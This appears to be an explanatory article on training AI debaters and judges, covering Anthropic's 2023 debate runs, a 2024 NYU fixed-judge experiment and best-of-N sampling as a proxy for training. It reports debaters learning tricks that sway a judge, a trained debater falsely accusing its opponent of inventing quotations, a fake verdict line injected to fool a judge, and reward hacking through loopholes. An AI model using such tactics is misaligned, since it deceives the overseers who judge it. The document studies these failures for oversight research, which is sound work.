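In each training debate, one model wrote both arguments, prompted once to defend answer A and once to defend answer B. The judge then read the question, the answers and the arguments, and produced a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Each debater's reward was the logit for its own answer's letter ("A" or "B") minus the logit for the other letter.

Suppose the judge gives A a logit of 2.0 and B a logit of 0.5. Debater A gets a reward of +1.5 and debater B gets −1.5. If the judge considers only these two answers, it assigns A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. Anthropic then updated the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the model can change in one update.

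This reward has no upper limit. At 95% confidence A would get about 2.9, and at 99% about 4.6, so a debater that has already convinced the judge still gains a lot by raising the judge's confidence further. If the reward were the probability itself, the same increase would add only 0.04. When Arnesen and colleagues compared the two rewards in their own set-up, debaters trained on plain probabilities won slightly more often.

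Anthropic initially added a second reward from a preference model, which scores text by predicting how much people would like it. If that model gave the two arguments 0.3 and 0.4, the totals in the example would be 1.8 and −1.1. With this reward, the game was no longer zero-sum, because both debaters could gain from better writing. Further experiments gave similar results without the second reward, so Anthropic concluded that the judge's logits were enough.

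Anthropic rewarded the debaters based on the judge's verdicts, never directly on the correct answer. For a random share of the questions, it also used the debates to train the judge to predict the correct letter after reading both arguments. If the correct answer in the example were B, debater A would still get +1.5 for its misleading argument, but the judge would become less likely to accept such an argument next time.

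In the first runs, Anthropic trained only the debaters, and they picked up stylistic tricks that the judge liked. A debater defending a wrong answer would always begin by conceding that the correct one might look right at first glance, and then claim that the passage better supported its own answer. Anthropic then added training for the judge in parallel, which stopped the trick from being a problem. Radhakrishnan described this in reply to a reader who had asked whether the debaters had started to write in ways people couldn't understand, which they hadn't.

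### What improved

Anthropic tested the models on the 500 held-out questions after 50 steps of training. Training and best-of-N sampling each raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and selecting among a trained debater's arguments raised them further. Bowman (2023), in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, put the total improvement at about 100 points. This is a modest gain, since the weaker debater would still win more than a third of the time.

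Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which model had produced them. The trained debaters seemed better at finding evidence and at choosing how to argue for their assigned answer. The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant throughout training, although Anthropic set no limit on quotations.

The judge also improved. Anthropic compared it with a "blind" judge that trained on the same questions but received only the question and the two answers, without the arguments.

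| Judge's training step | Accuracy with the debate | Accuracy of the blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge's 67% is well above the 50% that guessing would give, so the wording of some questions and answers probably hinted at which answer was correct. If the judge that read debates had improved only by learning such hints, for instance that correct answers tend to be phrased more carefully, the blind judge should have improved too. But the blind judge memorised answers to the training questions and got no better on new ones, which suggests that the other judge had learned something about evaluating arguments.

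The 4.6-point gain amounts to 23 of the 500 questions. Accuracy measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, but the comparison is more reliable than that suggests because all the judges answered the same questions.

### Why the judge improved

Bowman presented these results as a sign that debate works even as the dishonest debater becomes more effective, because "the overall system is better at truth-seeking". This is accurate as a description of the debaters and judge together, but the results don't support the conclusion that training the debaters made the judge more accurate.

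Each figure for accuracy with the debate is an average over all the debaters, from the untrained model to the most heavily trained one, with various amounts of best-of-N sampling. The judge changes between rows of the table but the debaters stay the same, so the 4.6 points measure what the judge gained from its own training on correct answers.

To measure what the debaters' training contributed, Anthropic also held the judge fixed and varied the debaters, plotting the accuracy of each version of the judge against the debaters' Elo. Radhakrishnan hoped that accuracy would rise with Elo, particularly for the most trained judge, but found no strong effect.

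This explains why later researchers describe the same experiment differently. Kenton and colleagues called the results promising in 2024, which is fair if the question is whether debaters and a judge can improve together. Arnesen and colleagues wrote that the work had failed to show a positive link between debaters' skill and judge accuracy, which they then found in their own experiment. Their description is the relevant one for a developer who can't keep training the judge because they have no answer key.

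The debaters' training may still have helped indirectly. The judge learned from arguments from debaters that were improving, and better arguments may be better training material. Anthropic could have tested this by training a judge on arguments from an unchanged debater, but it reported no such run.

The missing link between Elo and judge accuracy is partly good news, because both sides became more persuasive without making the judge noticeably easier to fool. If training had mainly taught the models to lie well, accuracy should have fallen as Elo rose. But 50 training steps and roughly 100 Elo points are a mild test, and the result depended on the two sides being evenly matched. When Anthropic paired debaters of unequal strength, judge accuracy depended heavily on whether the honest or the dishonest debater had the higher rating. After 50 steps, the judge handled such mismatches better than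 earlier versions had, though Radhakrishnan saw clear room for improvement. Self-play keeps the sides closely matched because both are the same model, but they would become less evenly matched if training improved the model's arguments for wrong answers more than its arguments for right ones.

The early runs with an untrained judge are less reassuring. They were the closest to ordinary debate training, and the debaters learned a phrase that persuaded the judge. The evidence is anecdotal, with no figures for how often the phrase worked or how it affected accuracy. It does show that training the judge, which required an answer key, mattered in the later runs.

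Radhakrishnan doubted that the flat relationship between Elo and accuracy was strong evidence against debate, and thought the limited capabilities of the models of the time were a more likely cause. Bowman likewise said language models had only recently become able to do the task at all. A debater that often misreads the story can become more persuasive without giving the judge better information.

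This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic had no stronger model to test it with, and Arnesen and colleagues later succeeded with a model of only 8 billion parameters, which counts against it. The debaters also learned to argue more persuasively while quoting the same amount of text to the judge, which may be at least as important.

Anthropic proposed a follow-up that would have separated the two effects. Researchers would train debaters and a judge together on several tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and train a new debater on a new task through self-play. If the frozen judge became more accurate as the new debater improved, the gain would be due to the debater's training. Anthropic had only one suitable task, and Radhakrishnan called the shortage of tasks and data the biggest obstacle to further progress.

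## The New York University experiment of 2024

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues at New York University ran an experiment close to the follow-up that Anthropic had proposed. They kept the judge fixed while training the debaters, so any change in the judge's accuracy had to come from the debaters. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Khan and colleagues had seen the same trend with prompted models, and Anthropic had looked for it during training but had not found it.

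### A judge that stays fixed

The debates again used the hardest QuALITY questions, and the judge could not see the story. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. In the first of two turns, each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's. In the second, each read both openings and wrote a reply without seeing the other's reply. A program marked the genuine quotations in the speeches. The judge then read all four speeches and gave its confidence in each answer.

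The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Without fine-tuning, it was overconfident, which made its probabilities a poor reward, and it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though consultants defended the wrong answer in half of the cases. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from two earlier studies to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, and the researchers left them in. Unlike Anthropic's judge, this one was trained to imitate people who hadn't read the story, so its training required no answer key.

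Fine-tuning also made the judge harder to trick. In preliminary experiments, the group added a line to speeches defending wrong answers that imitated the format of a verdict and named the speaker as the winner. This raised the error rate of ordinary GPT-4-Turbo by 10 percentage points but had no effect on a fine-tuned version. Training a debater against the ordinary model would have rewarded it for discovering that line.

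### How the debaters trained

The debaters started as a version of Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, adapted to read a whole story at once. At first it debated badly. In a debate about what a character wanted to ask his girlfriend, it began "Ladies and gentlemen, esteemed judge", marked no quotations from the story, and ran out of space mid-sentence.

The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples. This stage used 2,574 example speeches. People wrote 564 of them, and GPT-4-Turbo debaters produced the rest, picking each speech from 32 attempts.

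In the second stage, copies of the fine-tuned model debated each other to produce pairs of speeches for the same side, a procedure the researchers called branching rollouts. For example, in a debate on the question about why the family is travelling, the two speeches being compared might both defend the money answer.

1. This debater writes two openings and its opponent writes one, which makes two versions of the first turn.

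2. In each version, the debater writes two replies and its opponent writes one, which makes four complete debates.

3. The judge reads all four debates. Each reply appears in only one, so its score is the judge's confidence in the money answer at the end of that debate. Each opening appears in two, so its score is the average of two confidences.

If the debates that begin with the first opening end at 85% and 75% confidence in the money answer, and those that begin with the second end at 65% and 55%, the openings score 0.8 and 0.6. The four debates yield three pairs, one of openings and two of replies. Arnesen and colleagues did this for both sides of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 pairs.

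Ordinary DPO uses only the information about which speech in a pair is better. A pair that scored 0.51 and 0.50 has the same target as one that scored 0.9 and 0.1. The modified version turns the difference in scores into a target probability that speech y₀ is better than speech y₁:

P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(γC₀ − γC₁)

C₀ and C₁ are the two scores, γ is a constant that determines how much a difference in confidence matters, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. For debate, γ was 7, so the two openings have a target of σ(7 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.6) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80. Each pair of replies in the example has a target of about 0.67, and a pair that scored 0.51 and 0.50 would have a target of about 0.52.

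The model's own preference between the speeches depends on how training has changed their probabilities:

P_θ(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training writes speech y in response to its prompt, and π_ref(y) is the same probability for a frozen reference model. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the cross-entropy between P_θ and the target. A small additional loss term pushes up the probability of the better speech.

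For the two openings, P_θ equals the target when the expression in square brackets is 2.8. At that point the model has raised the odds of writing the first opening rather than the second by a factor of about 16, and this part of the loss stops raising them. In ordinary DPO the target would be 1, which no finite change can reach, so the loss would keep raising the odds even for a nearly tied pair. The extra information seems to help. In a trial with one iteration of training, a model trained on the logit of the judge's confidence won 71% of its debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO, and one trained on the logarithm won 67%.

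After the first iteration, the group collected another 7,512 pairs from the improved model, combined them with the old pairs, and trained again from the fine-tuned starting point. The main results come from checkpoints saved during this second iteration.

Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters with direct preference optimization (DPO) because it was easier to implement and tune than standard reinforcement learning. The judge scored speeches in only two batches, whereas in online reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new speeches as its weights change, and the judge scores those. If training on the first batch made the model more likely to try a new trick, the judge could reward that trick only in the second batch. This method gives the debaters much less opportunity to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses than a long reinforcement learning run would.

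### Two stronger baselines

Earlier studies had compared debate with a single consultant, a baseline that does badly if the judge tends to believe whoever is speaking. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant with the same method as the debaters, rewarding it for convincing the judge on its own. They presented its speeches to the judge in three ways.

In single consultancy, the judge reads one consultant defending one answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a separate consultancy for each answer, and the researchers average the two verdicts. Suppose the judge is 70% confident in the missionary answer after reading the case for it, and 60% confident in the money answer after reading the other case. The second verdict leaves 40% for the missionary answer, so the average is 55% and the missionary answer wins. Averaging cancels out the judge's tendency to believe consultants if that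 tendency is equally strong for both answers. Any gain over single consultancy comes from this correction and from having evidence for both answers.

In double consultancy, the judge reads the speeches for both answers in one transcript and gives one verdict. Its gain over ensembled consultancy measures the value of comparing the arguments directly. Unlike debaters, the consultants never read each other's speeches and were never rewarded in training for beating an opponent.

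The table shows judge accuracy averaged over all checkpoints. A question counts as easier if the fine-tuned debater chose the correct answer when it could pick its own side. It chose correctly 66% of the time.

| Protocol | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
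| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points, but showing the judge a consultant's case for each answer side by side, without any debate, was enough to gain seven of them. Seeing both cases probably also explains some of debate's large advantage over consultancy in the prompted experiments. The remaining two points come almost entirely from the harder questions, where help matters most.

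### What happened to judge accuracy

To measure skill, Arnesen and colleagues ran a tournament between checkpoints. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend. According to the resulting Elo ratings, the fine-tuned starting model would win 31% of its debates against an average opponent in the tournament, and the fully trained model would win 67%. In debates between the two, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time.

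The researchers then had each checkpoint debate a copy of itself on 433 test questions. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the starting model (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both the easier and the harder questions (p < 10⁻⁴ for each). A rise on only the easier ones could have meant that debate works only when the debaters can already recognise the right answer.

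The consultant also became more persuasive. The judge sided with it 36% of the time before this stage of training and about half the time afterwards, but became no more accurate. Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Their judge sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, so the drop in accuracy may have had as much to do with the judge as with consultancy.

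This result supports the claim that learning to win makes debaters more useful to a judge, and it is better evidence than the prompted experiments could give. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the more persuasive debaters were often more capable models. In this experiment, every debater came from the same 8-billion-parameter model and differed only in how much it had trained.

The effect is small, however. Four percentage points on 433 questions is about 17 questions, so the very low p-value presumably comes from combining many debates across checkpoints. The p-value is a good reason to think the trend in this training run is real, but it can't show that another run or another kind of question would produce it.

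### What the debaters learned

The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. This plausibly explains the judge's improvement, because the judge can see only the quoted parts of the story. It may also explain why Anthropic found no such improvement, since its debaters quoted roughly the same amount of text throughout training, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

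The consultant, by contrast, used 70% fewer quotations by the end of training, although the results varied so much that this decline was barely significant. It also became repetitive, with 98% of the quoted material in its second speech coming from its first.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned to persuade judges in general or only the one they had trained against. They showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned, and compared each checkpoint's win rate under the two judges. The win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Debaters that became more convincing to the original judge almost always became more convincing to GPT-4o as well, while much of what the consultants learned seems to have worked only on their own judge.

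The correlation is evidence against the narrowest kind of judge hacking, in which a debater exploits a quirk of one model. But OpenAI made both judges, so they may share weaknesses. If both gave too much weight to long quotations, a debater that padded its speeches with them would win more often with both judges, and the correlation would still be high.

The published transcripts contain some padding of this kind. In the debate about the girlfriend, the debaters disagree about whether the character's proposal is that she live with him for a while or marry him forever. The starting model found a few relevant quotations, then repeated the same sentences until it ran out of space. After training, the debater arguing for the temporary arrangement quoted much more of the proposal the character had rehearsed, including "I want to share my life with you for a while." Its opponent also used some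 relevant quotations, but filled the rest of its speech with a long passage in which the character kicks a broken lift door and phones to complain.

The trained debater had also learned to falsely accuse its opponent of using a quotation that was not in the text, although the program had marked the quotation as genuine. It first made the accusation in its opening speech, before it could have read anything its opponent had written. It repeated the claim in its reply, then quoted the same sentence itself. The judge could dismiss the accusation by looking at the markings, but on a task with no automatic check, it would have had to decide which debater to believe. One transcript is not enough to tell how common this was, but two iterations of training had evidently not eliminated it.

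### Rebuttals and the effect of an opponent

Debate beat double consultancy by only two points, even though only the debaters could answer each other, which suggests that rebuttals mattered little. To test this further, Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply. The judge was as accurate with these as with two-turn debates.

The claim that rebuttals add little therefore still held after this training. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters may not have produced meaningful rebuttals or that the judge may not have used them, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two. The first seems likely, because many of the replies in the transcripts mostly restate the openings. A more capable debater might learn to write better rebuttals.

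The one-turn experiment also best isolates the effect of training debaters against an opponent. With only one turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, which in both cases reads two speeches written by models that could not see each other's work. The models differ only in their training, in which a debater's reward depended on how its speech compared with an opponent's, while a consultant's depended on its speech alone.

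Early in training, the judge was equally accurate with debate and consultancy checkpoints. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultancy checkpoint. Competing against an opponent seems to have taught the models something useful to the judge, even though they never got to rebut anything. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a speech with better evidence, so debaters have less to gain from making one.

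The evidence that debate training helps the judge is stronger than the evidence that consultancy training does not. In the group's preliminary one-turn experiments, double consultancy was as accurate as debate, and its accuracy rose just as much with the debaters' skill. Those experiments were a less direct test of training, because they mixed models of different sizes, with different fine-tuning data and amounts of best-of-N sampling. In the final one-turn experiment, the judge's accuracy also tended to rise with the consultants' skill under single and ensembled consultancy. The trend was too noisy to be significant (p > 0.15), but it may still be real.

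### How far the result extends

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was a much more capable model than the 8-billion-parameter debaters, whose only advantage was access to the story. Even with the story, the fine-tuned debater chose the correct answer only 66% of the time, while the judge chose it 77% of the time after reading debates. The comparison is slightly unfair because the debater was trained to defend answers, not to choose them. Still, because the judge was the stronger model, the experiment is a poor test of the usual worry about debate, which is that a strong debater will learn to fool a weak judge.

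The debaters also had easy ways to improve. A model that repeats itself and quotes little can win more debates by quoting more, which also informs the judge. After that, further gains might have to come from less helpful tactics. Arnesen and colleagues note that in Khan and colleagues' results, the link between skill and judge accuracy was already unclear among GPT-4-level debaters. They also say that stronger models might learn to use obfuscated arguments, which are long, complicated chains of reasoning that contain a mistake but that the honest debater can't refute simply and concisely. Two short speeches about a science-fiction story leave little room for such an argument.

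Prompted debate had worked best on hidden-text questions, and Arnesen and colleagues warn that access to a text may be a poor stand-in for superior reasoning. Kenton and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments used mathematics, list the assigned sides and the use of DPO among the main differences from their work. Their aim also differed, as they wanted to know whether debate makes the trained model's answers more accurate.

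Assigning the sides also guaranteed that one of the two answers was correct. When a model chooses its own answers, both will sometimes be wrong, and the judge's choice between them still has to improve the model. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called this problem underexplored. He expected it to be solvable, but thought that models were not yet very good at debating or judging. He also thought that making debate competitive would probably take a lot of human feedback, with investment on the scale that companies already put into training on human approval.

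## Best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for training

Training runs are expensive, and a failed one is hard to interpret. If debaters learn nothing useful, the cause may be the rules of the debate or just the learning rate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict the effects of training without changing any weights.

### Three kinds of approximation

The approach that needs the least compute is to run ordinary debates with the starting model and measure, for example, how often the judge is right or how much more reward correct proposals earn than wrong ones. Researchers can use these statistics to choose prompts and to estimate which way the first training updates would push the model, but they can learn little from them about later updates.

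Results from coding suggest that statistics measured before training can be a misleading guide to what happens during it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 reinforcement learning runs in which small language models wrote programs and could also earn reward through a loophole, for instance by supplying their own tests. For each run they recorded the takeover step, when at least half of the model's outputs exploited the loophole. Models that exploited it more often before training sometimes took longer to reach this step. The timing also varied widely between runs that began from the same model, depending on the order of the problems, the number of outputs per problem and the learning rate. Deng and colleagues made better predictions by training a very small model ten times and fitting a simulator to those runs. For a larger model trained in new ways, the simulator's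 error for the typical takeover step was about 11%. These experiments did not involve debate, but a debate judge is also an imperfect source of reward.

Best-of-N sampling approximates training better than statistics from the original model do, because it imitates a model that has already shifted towards what the judge likes. However, it can only select behaviour that the original model produces reasonably often.

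The remaining approach changes what the model reads. A researcher can show the model its earlier attempts and their rewards, or have another model rewrite its instructions until the reward goes up. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes GEPA, a tool that does the latter. If cheating raises the reward, GEPA writes instructions that recommend it, usually in plain English. According to a summary published by MATS, a research training programme, deleting those instructions before using the model made it better behaved and preserved its legitimate gains. New instructions can bring out strategies that the model would almost never try without them. But reinforcement learning works quite differently, and it can also strengthen habits that nobody would think to write down, such as making each speech slightly longer.

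### How best-of-N changes a model's answers

A model writes a pool of N answers to a question, and the judge's scores rank them from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). Best-of-n draws n answers from the pool at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest rank.

The probability that all n draws have rank r or lower is (r/N)^n. The probability that they all rank below r is ((r − 1)/N)^n. Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability that best-of-n selects the answer of rank r:

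P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With a pool of four answers, the probabilities are:

| Rank | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest score) | 0.25 | 0.0625 | under 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.0553 |
| 4 (highest score) | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.9437 |

Whether a larger n raises accuracy depends on where the judge ranks the correct answers. If two of the four answers are correct and they have ranks 2 and 4, with 4 the highest, accuracy rises from 50% at n = 1 to 62.5% at n = 2 and about 94% at n = 10. If they have ranks 1 and 3, it falls to 37.5% at n = 2 and about 6% at n = 10. A researcher can calculate these figures from one scored pool, without sampling again for each n.

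The usual measure of how far a method has moved from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the new method produces, take the logarithm of how much more probable it has become, then average. The standard expression for best-of-n is

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. At n = 10 this is 2.303 − 0.9, or about 1.40, which corresponds to outputs becoming roughly four times as probable.

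Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is only an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can always choose the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. At n = 10 the expression gives about twice the true value. The expression is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, which is a safe assumption for whole programs or speeches.

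A more serious problem arises in comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the imitations. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n followed

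d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the imitation. The true score therefore rises until d = α/(2β), then falls as the language model exploits the imitation's mistakes. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and moved much further from the original model for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods have optimised, so the figure of 1.40 can't tell anyone how many training steps best-of-10 is worth.

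Best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked more alike when the researchers plotted the true score against the score that the optimiser was trying to raise. Even then, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that one formula fitted both best-of-N and policy tilting, which makes an output more probable the higher it scores. This is limited support for comparing best-of-N with training, because best-of-N and policy tilting both only reweight what the original model can already write.

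### Optimising both sides of a debate

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N to pick speeches against a placeholder opponent. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment instead built a tree of moves for both sides and measured whether the proposer's answers became more accurate. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge read every solution-critique pair and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. Each pair's score was the judge's probability of "yes" divided by its total probability of "yes" and "no".

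The calculation then works from the inside of the tree outwards.

1. For each solution, rank the critiques by how far they lower the judge's score, and use the formula to calculate how often a best-of-m critic would choose each one.

2. Average the judge's scores for that solution using those probabilities. This gives the solution's value against a critic of that strength.

3. Rank the solutions by value, and use the formula again to calculate how often a best-of-n proposer would choose each one.

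4. Add up the probabilities of the correct solutions. The total is the proposer's accuracy.

Suppose there are only two solutions, a correct one and a wrong one, with two critiques each. The judge scores the correct solution 0.80 after one critique and 0.60 after the other. It scores the wrong solution 0.95 after a weak critique and 0.50 after one that finds the mistake. If the critic chooses at random, the average score is 0.70 for the correct solution and 0.725 for the wrong one, so a best-of-2 proposer chooses the wrong one 75% of the time. A best-of-2 critic uses its stronger critique 75% of the time, which lowers the average scores to 0.65 and about 0.61. The correct solution then scores higher, so the proposer's accuracy rises from 25% to 75%.

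To include rebuttals, Arcadia Alignment generated 20 for each critique and started the calculation one level deeper, with the proposer selecting the rebuttals that raised the judge's score most. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model, which cost around $500, plus $3 for the judge. One pass through the experiment's 28 questions would therefore cost about $14,000. Each further round multiplies the number of calls, so the method is cheap only for short debates.

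The questions were competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. The judge in the main experiments was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model that saw the same problem as the debaters. Arcadia Alignment prompted the critic never to concede, even if the solution was right, so these critics were more adversarial than those used by Elasky and colleagues, which could agree with the proposer.

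### Adding critics and rebuttals

With no critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score made the programming answers less accurate, even though the judge scored them higher. On the ARC puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A weak judge's score can therefore be a useful reward on one task and a harmful one on another. The same harm can occur outside debate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cases with ordinary reward models in which the true reward fell as soon as best-of-N selection began.

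Adding an unoptimised critic countered the problem. On the programming problems and the Lean proofs, the judge approved fewer solutions, and the ones that best-of-N selected were more often correct. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and ARC puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where they also increased the proposer's win rate more than on the other tasks. This suggests that the proposer was talking the judge out of valid objections on Lean. The judge couldn't run the proof, and it may have trouble telling a confident but false explanation of why a step works from a true one.

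Arcadia Alignment gave a lone proposer as many additional thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and ARC, so extra text alone did not explain the gains on those two tasks. On Lean, the additional thinking helped more than debate did.

The broad pattern also appeared with other debaters and judges, and on 30 more questions that Arcadia Alignment picked at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right. But the main programming result comes from 10 questions, and accuracy on the programming and ARC tasks was close to its ceiling once the debates included rebuttals. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that critics can protect against a weak judge than it is of how much they protect.

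### The null result for stronger critics

Self-play trains the critic as well as the proposer. Arcadia Alignment imitated the critic's training with best-of-10 sampling and compared the resulting critic with an unoptimised one. Proposer accuracy differed negligibly on all three tasks, and optimising the rebuttals made no detectable difference either. A prompted critic therefore seemed to provide nearly all of the benefit.

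This result is surprising because the method's theory relies on a strong opponent, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A stronger critic can only change the outcome by changing how the solutions rank. The rankings barely change when the critic has few critiques to choose from, and better rankings barely help a proposer that has few solutions to choose from. Selecting more strictly increases both the change in rankings and its benefit to the proposer, but it also makes the estimates noisier because they depend on fewer samples. With a best-of-10 critic, for example, the strongest five critiques in a pool of 50 receive 65% of the weight. Arcadia Alignment therefore says that its results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

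A follow-up comment on the post separated two effects of extra critiques, which can give a steadier estimate of how well a solution stands up to ordinary criticism or supply one especially damaging attack. The first effect was large, but the second was minimal except on programming problems with both a critic and rebuttals. This affects how to interpret the null result, because even the "unoptimised" critic in the main experiment was an average over 50 critiques. A training run that gives each solution a single critique would have a much noisier reward than the tree does, although many updates could average out some of that noise.

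Results also varied between questions. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because it selected critiques that gave a specific input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the selected critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimisation lowered accuracy.

One of the successful critiques is less impressive on inspection. In that problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped tree and moves at random until it has visited every point. The proposer had guessed a formula for the expected number of moves. A weak critique tried several small cases and claimed the formula matched each time, but still insisted it was wrong. The judge then scored the solution 0.59. The selected critique tried a tree with two ends, each one move from the centre. It said the right answer was 4 and the formula gave 6, and the judge's score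 fell to zero.

The critique is right that the formula gives 6 and that 6 is wrong, but the correct answer is 5. The walker takes one move to reach the first end, one to return to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the other end. Best-of-N selection had picked a critique with the right verdict but incorrect arithmetic, and the judge had not caught the error. A critic that learned to make such claims confidently might also win with them against correct solutions.

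### Is success here necessary for success in training?

Arcadia Alignment claims that a good result with best-of-N is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with the same debate rules and type of task. If so, researchers could reject protocols that do poorly with best-of-N without training any models.

There is a good argument for the "necessary" part. If the judge ranks wrong solutions above right ones among the model's current outputs, reinforcement learning will start by rewarding those wrong solutions. Best-of-N can expose this before training makes it worse. It uses no more samples than a single training step, and real training takes many steps, but Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-N has a stronger effect than one step because it applies the selection directly to the outputs, while a training step spreads its effect thinly through the weights. The proposer's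 win rate rose by more than 20 points, far more than one step would achieve, and in some cases the selection was strong enough to produce judge hacking. Arcadia Alignment also infers from the results of Gao and colleagues that the slope of accuracy against win rate is more likely to carry over to training than the accuracy itself.

These are reasons to trust best-of-N about the start of training, but debate rules could fail with best-of-N and still work with trained debaters. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher true score than best-of-N could. Training can also teach skills. A critic that can't calculate a counterexample may learn to, which could make previously useless debate rules useful. Training may even prevent some mistakes because the same weights must serve every question. If the judge overrates a different wrong solution on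 each question, best-of-N selects every one of them, while a trained debater may learn to solve problems properly because no other habit is rewarded on most questions.

To explain the null result, Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may help only after the proposer has learned to exploit the prompted one, which might take more optimisation than best-of-20 supplies. If so, a protocol could benefit from self-play in training even if it shows no benefit in this test. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary training with frozen critics did no better than training with no critic, so a prompted critic may not be enough once the proposer's weights change. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its predictions with full training runs. Until someone makes that comparison, a protocol's failure with best-of-N is a good reason to doubt it but not enough to rule it out.

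The "not sufficient" part is much safer, because training can go wrong in several ways that this procedure can't detect.

### What sampling leaves out

Best-of-N starts afresh on every question, so what it selects on one doesn't carry over to the next. Training uses the same weights for every question, so a trick that works on any question can spread. The opening concession that Anthropic's debaters learned in 2023 was such a trick. In the coding experiments, Deng and colleagues identified particular problems where rewarding a hack made the model more likely to hack other problems. Arcadia Alignment says its procedure can't be used to study universal methods of fooling the judge.

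The judge in the main experiments also had to answer in a single token, without reasoning first. Ranking 50 solutions requires finely graded scores, and a judge that reasons and then votes several times would produce many ties. A realistic training run would probably use a judge that reasons. Arcadia Alignment tested one on the programming problems, sampling eight verdicts per transcript, and found little change except that a proposer without a critic became more accurate. That makes the limitation less worrying for programming, but Arcadia did not run this test on ARC or Lean.

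The debaters also had no private space to reason, a choice made to save money. A critic therefore had to start criticizing before it had found a mistake, and it often raised several false objections before reaching a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust it. A critic that could think first might submit only the real objection, so these experiments may understate what critics can contribute. But private reasoning could also help a critic invent more convincing false objections.

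The hardest limit to remove is that sampling misses rare behaviour. Imagine a trick that always persuades the judge but appears in only one output in 1,000. The probability of seeing it at least once in 20 samples is

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. In a pool of 50 it is still only about 5%. Across the 1,400 solutions to all 28 questions, the trick would turn up once or twice on average, too seldom to affect the results. Drawing more samples helps only slowly, because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable as before. Best-of-10 could raise the trick's overall frequency from 0.1% to 1% at most.

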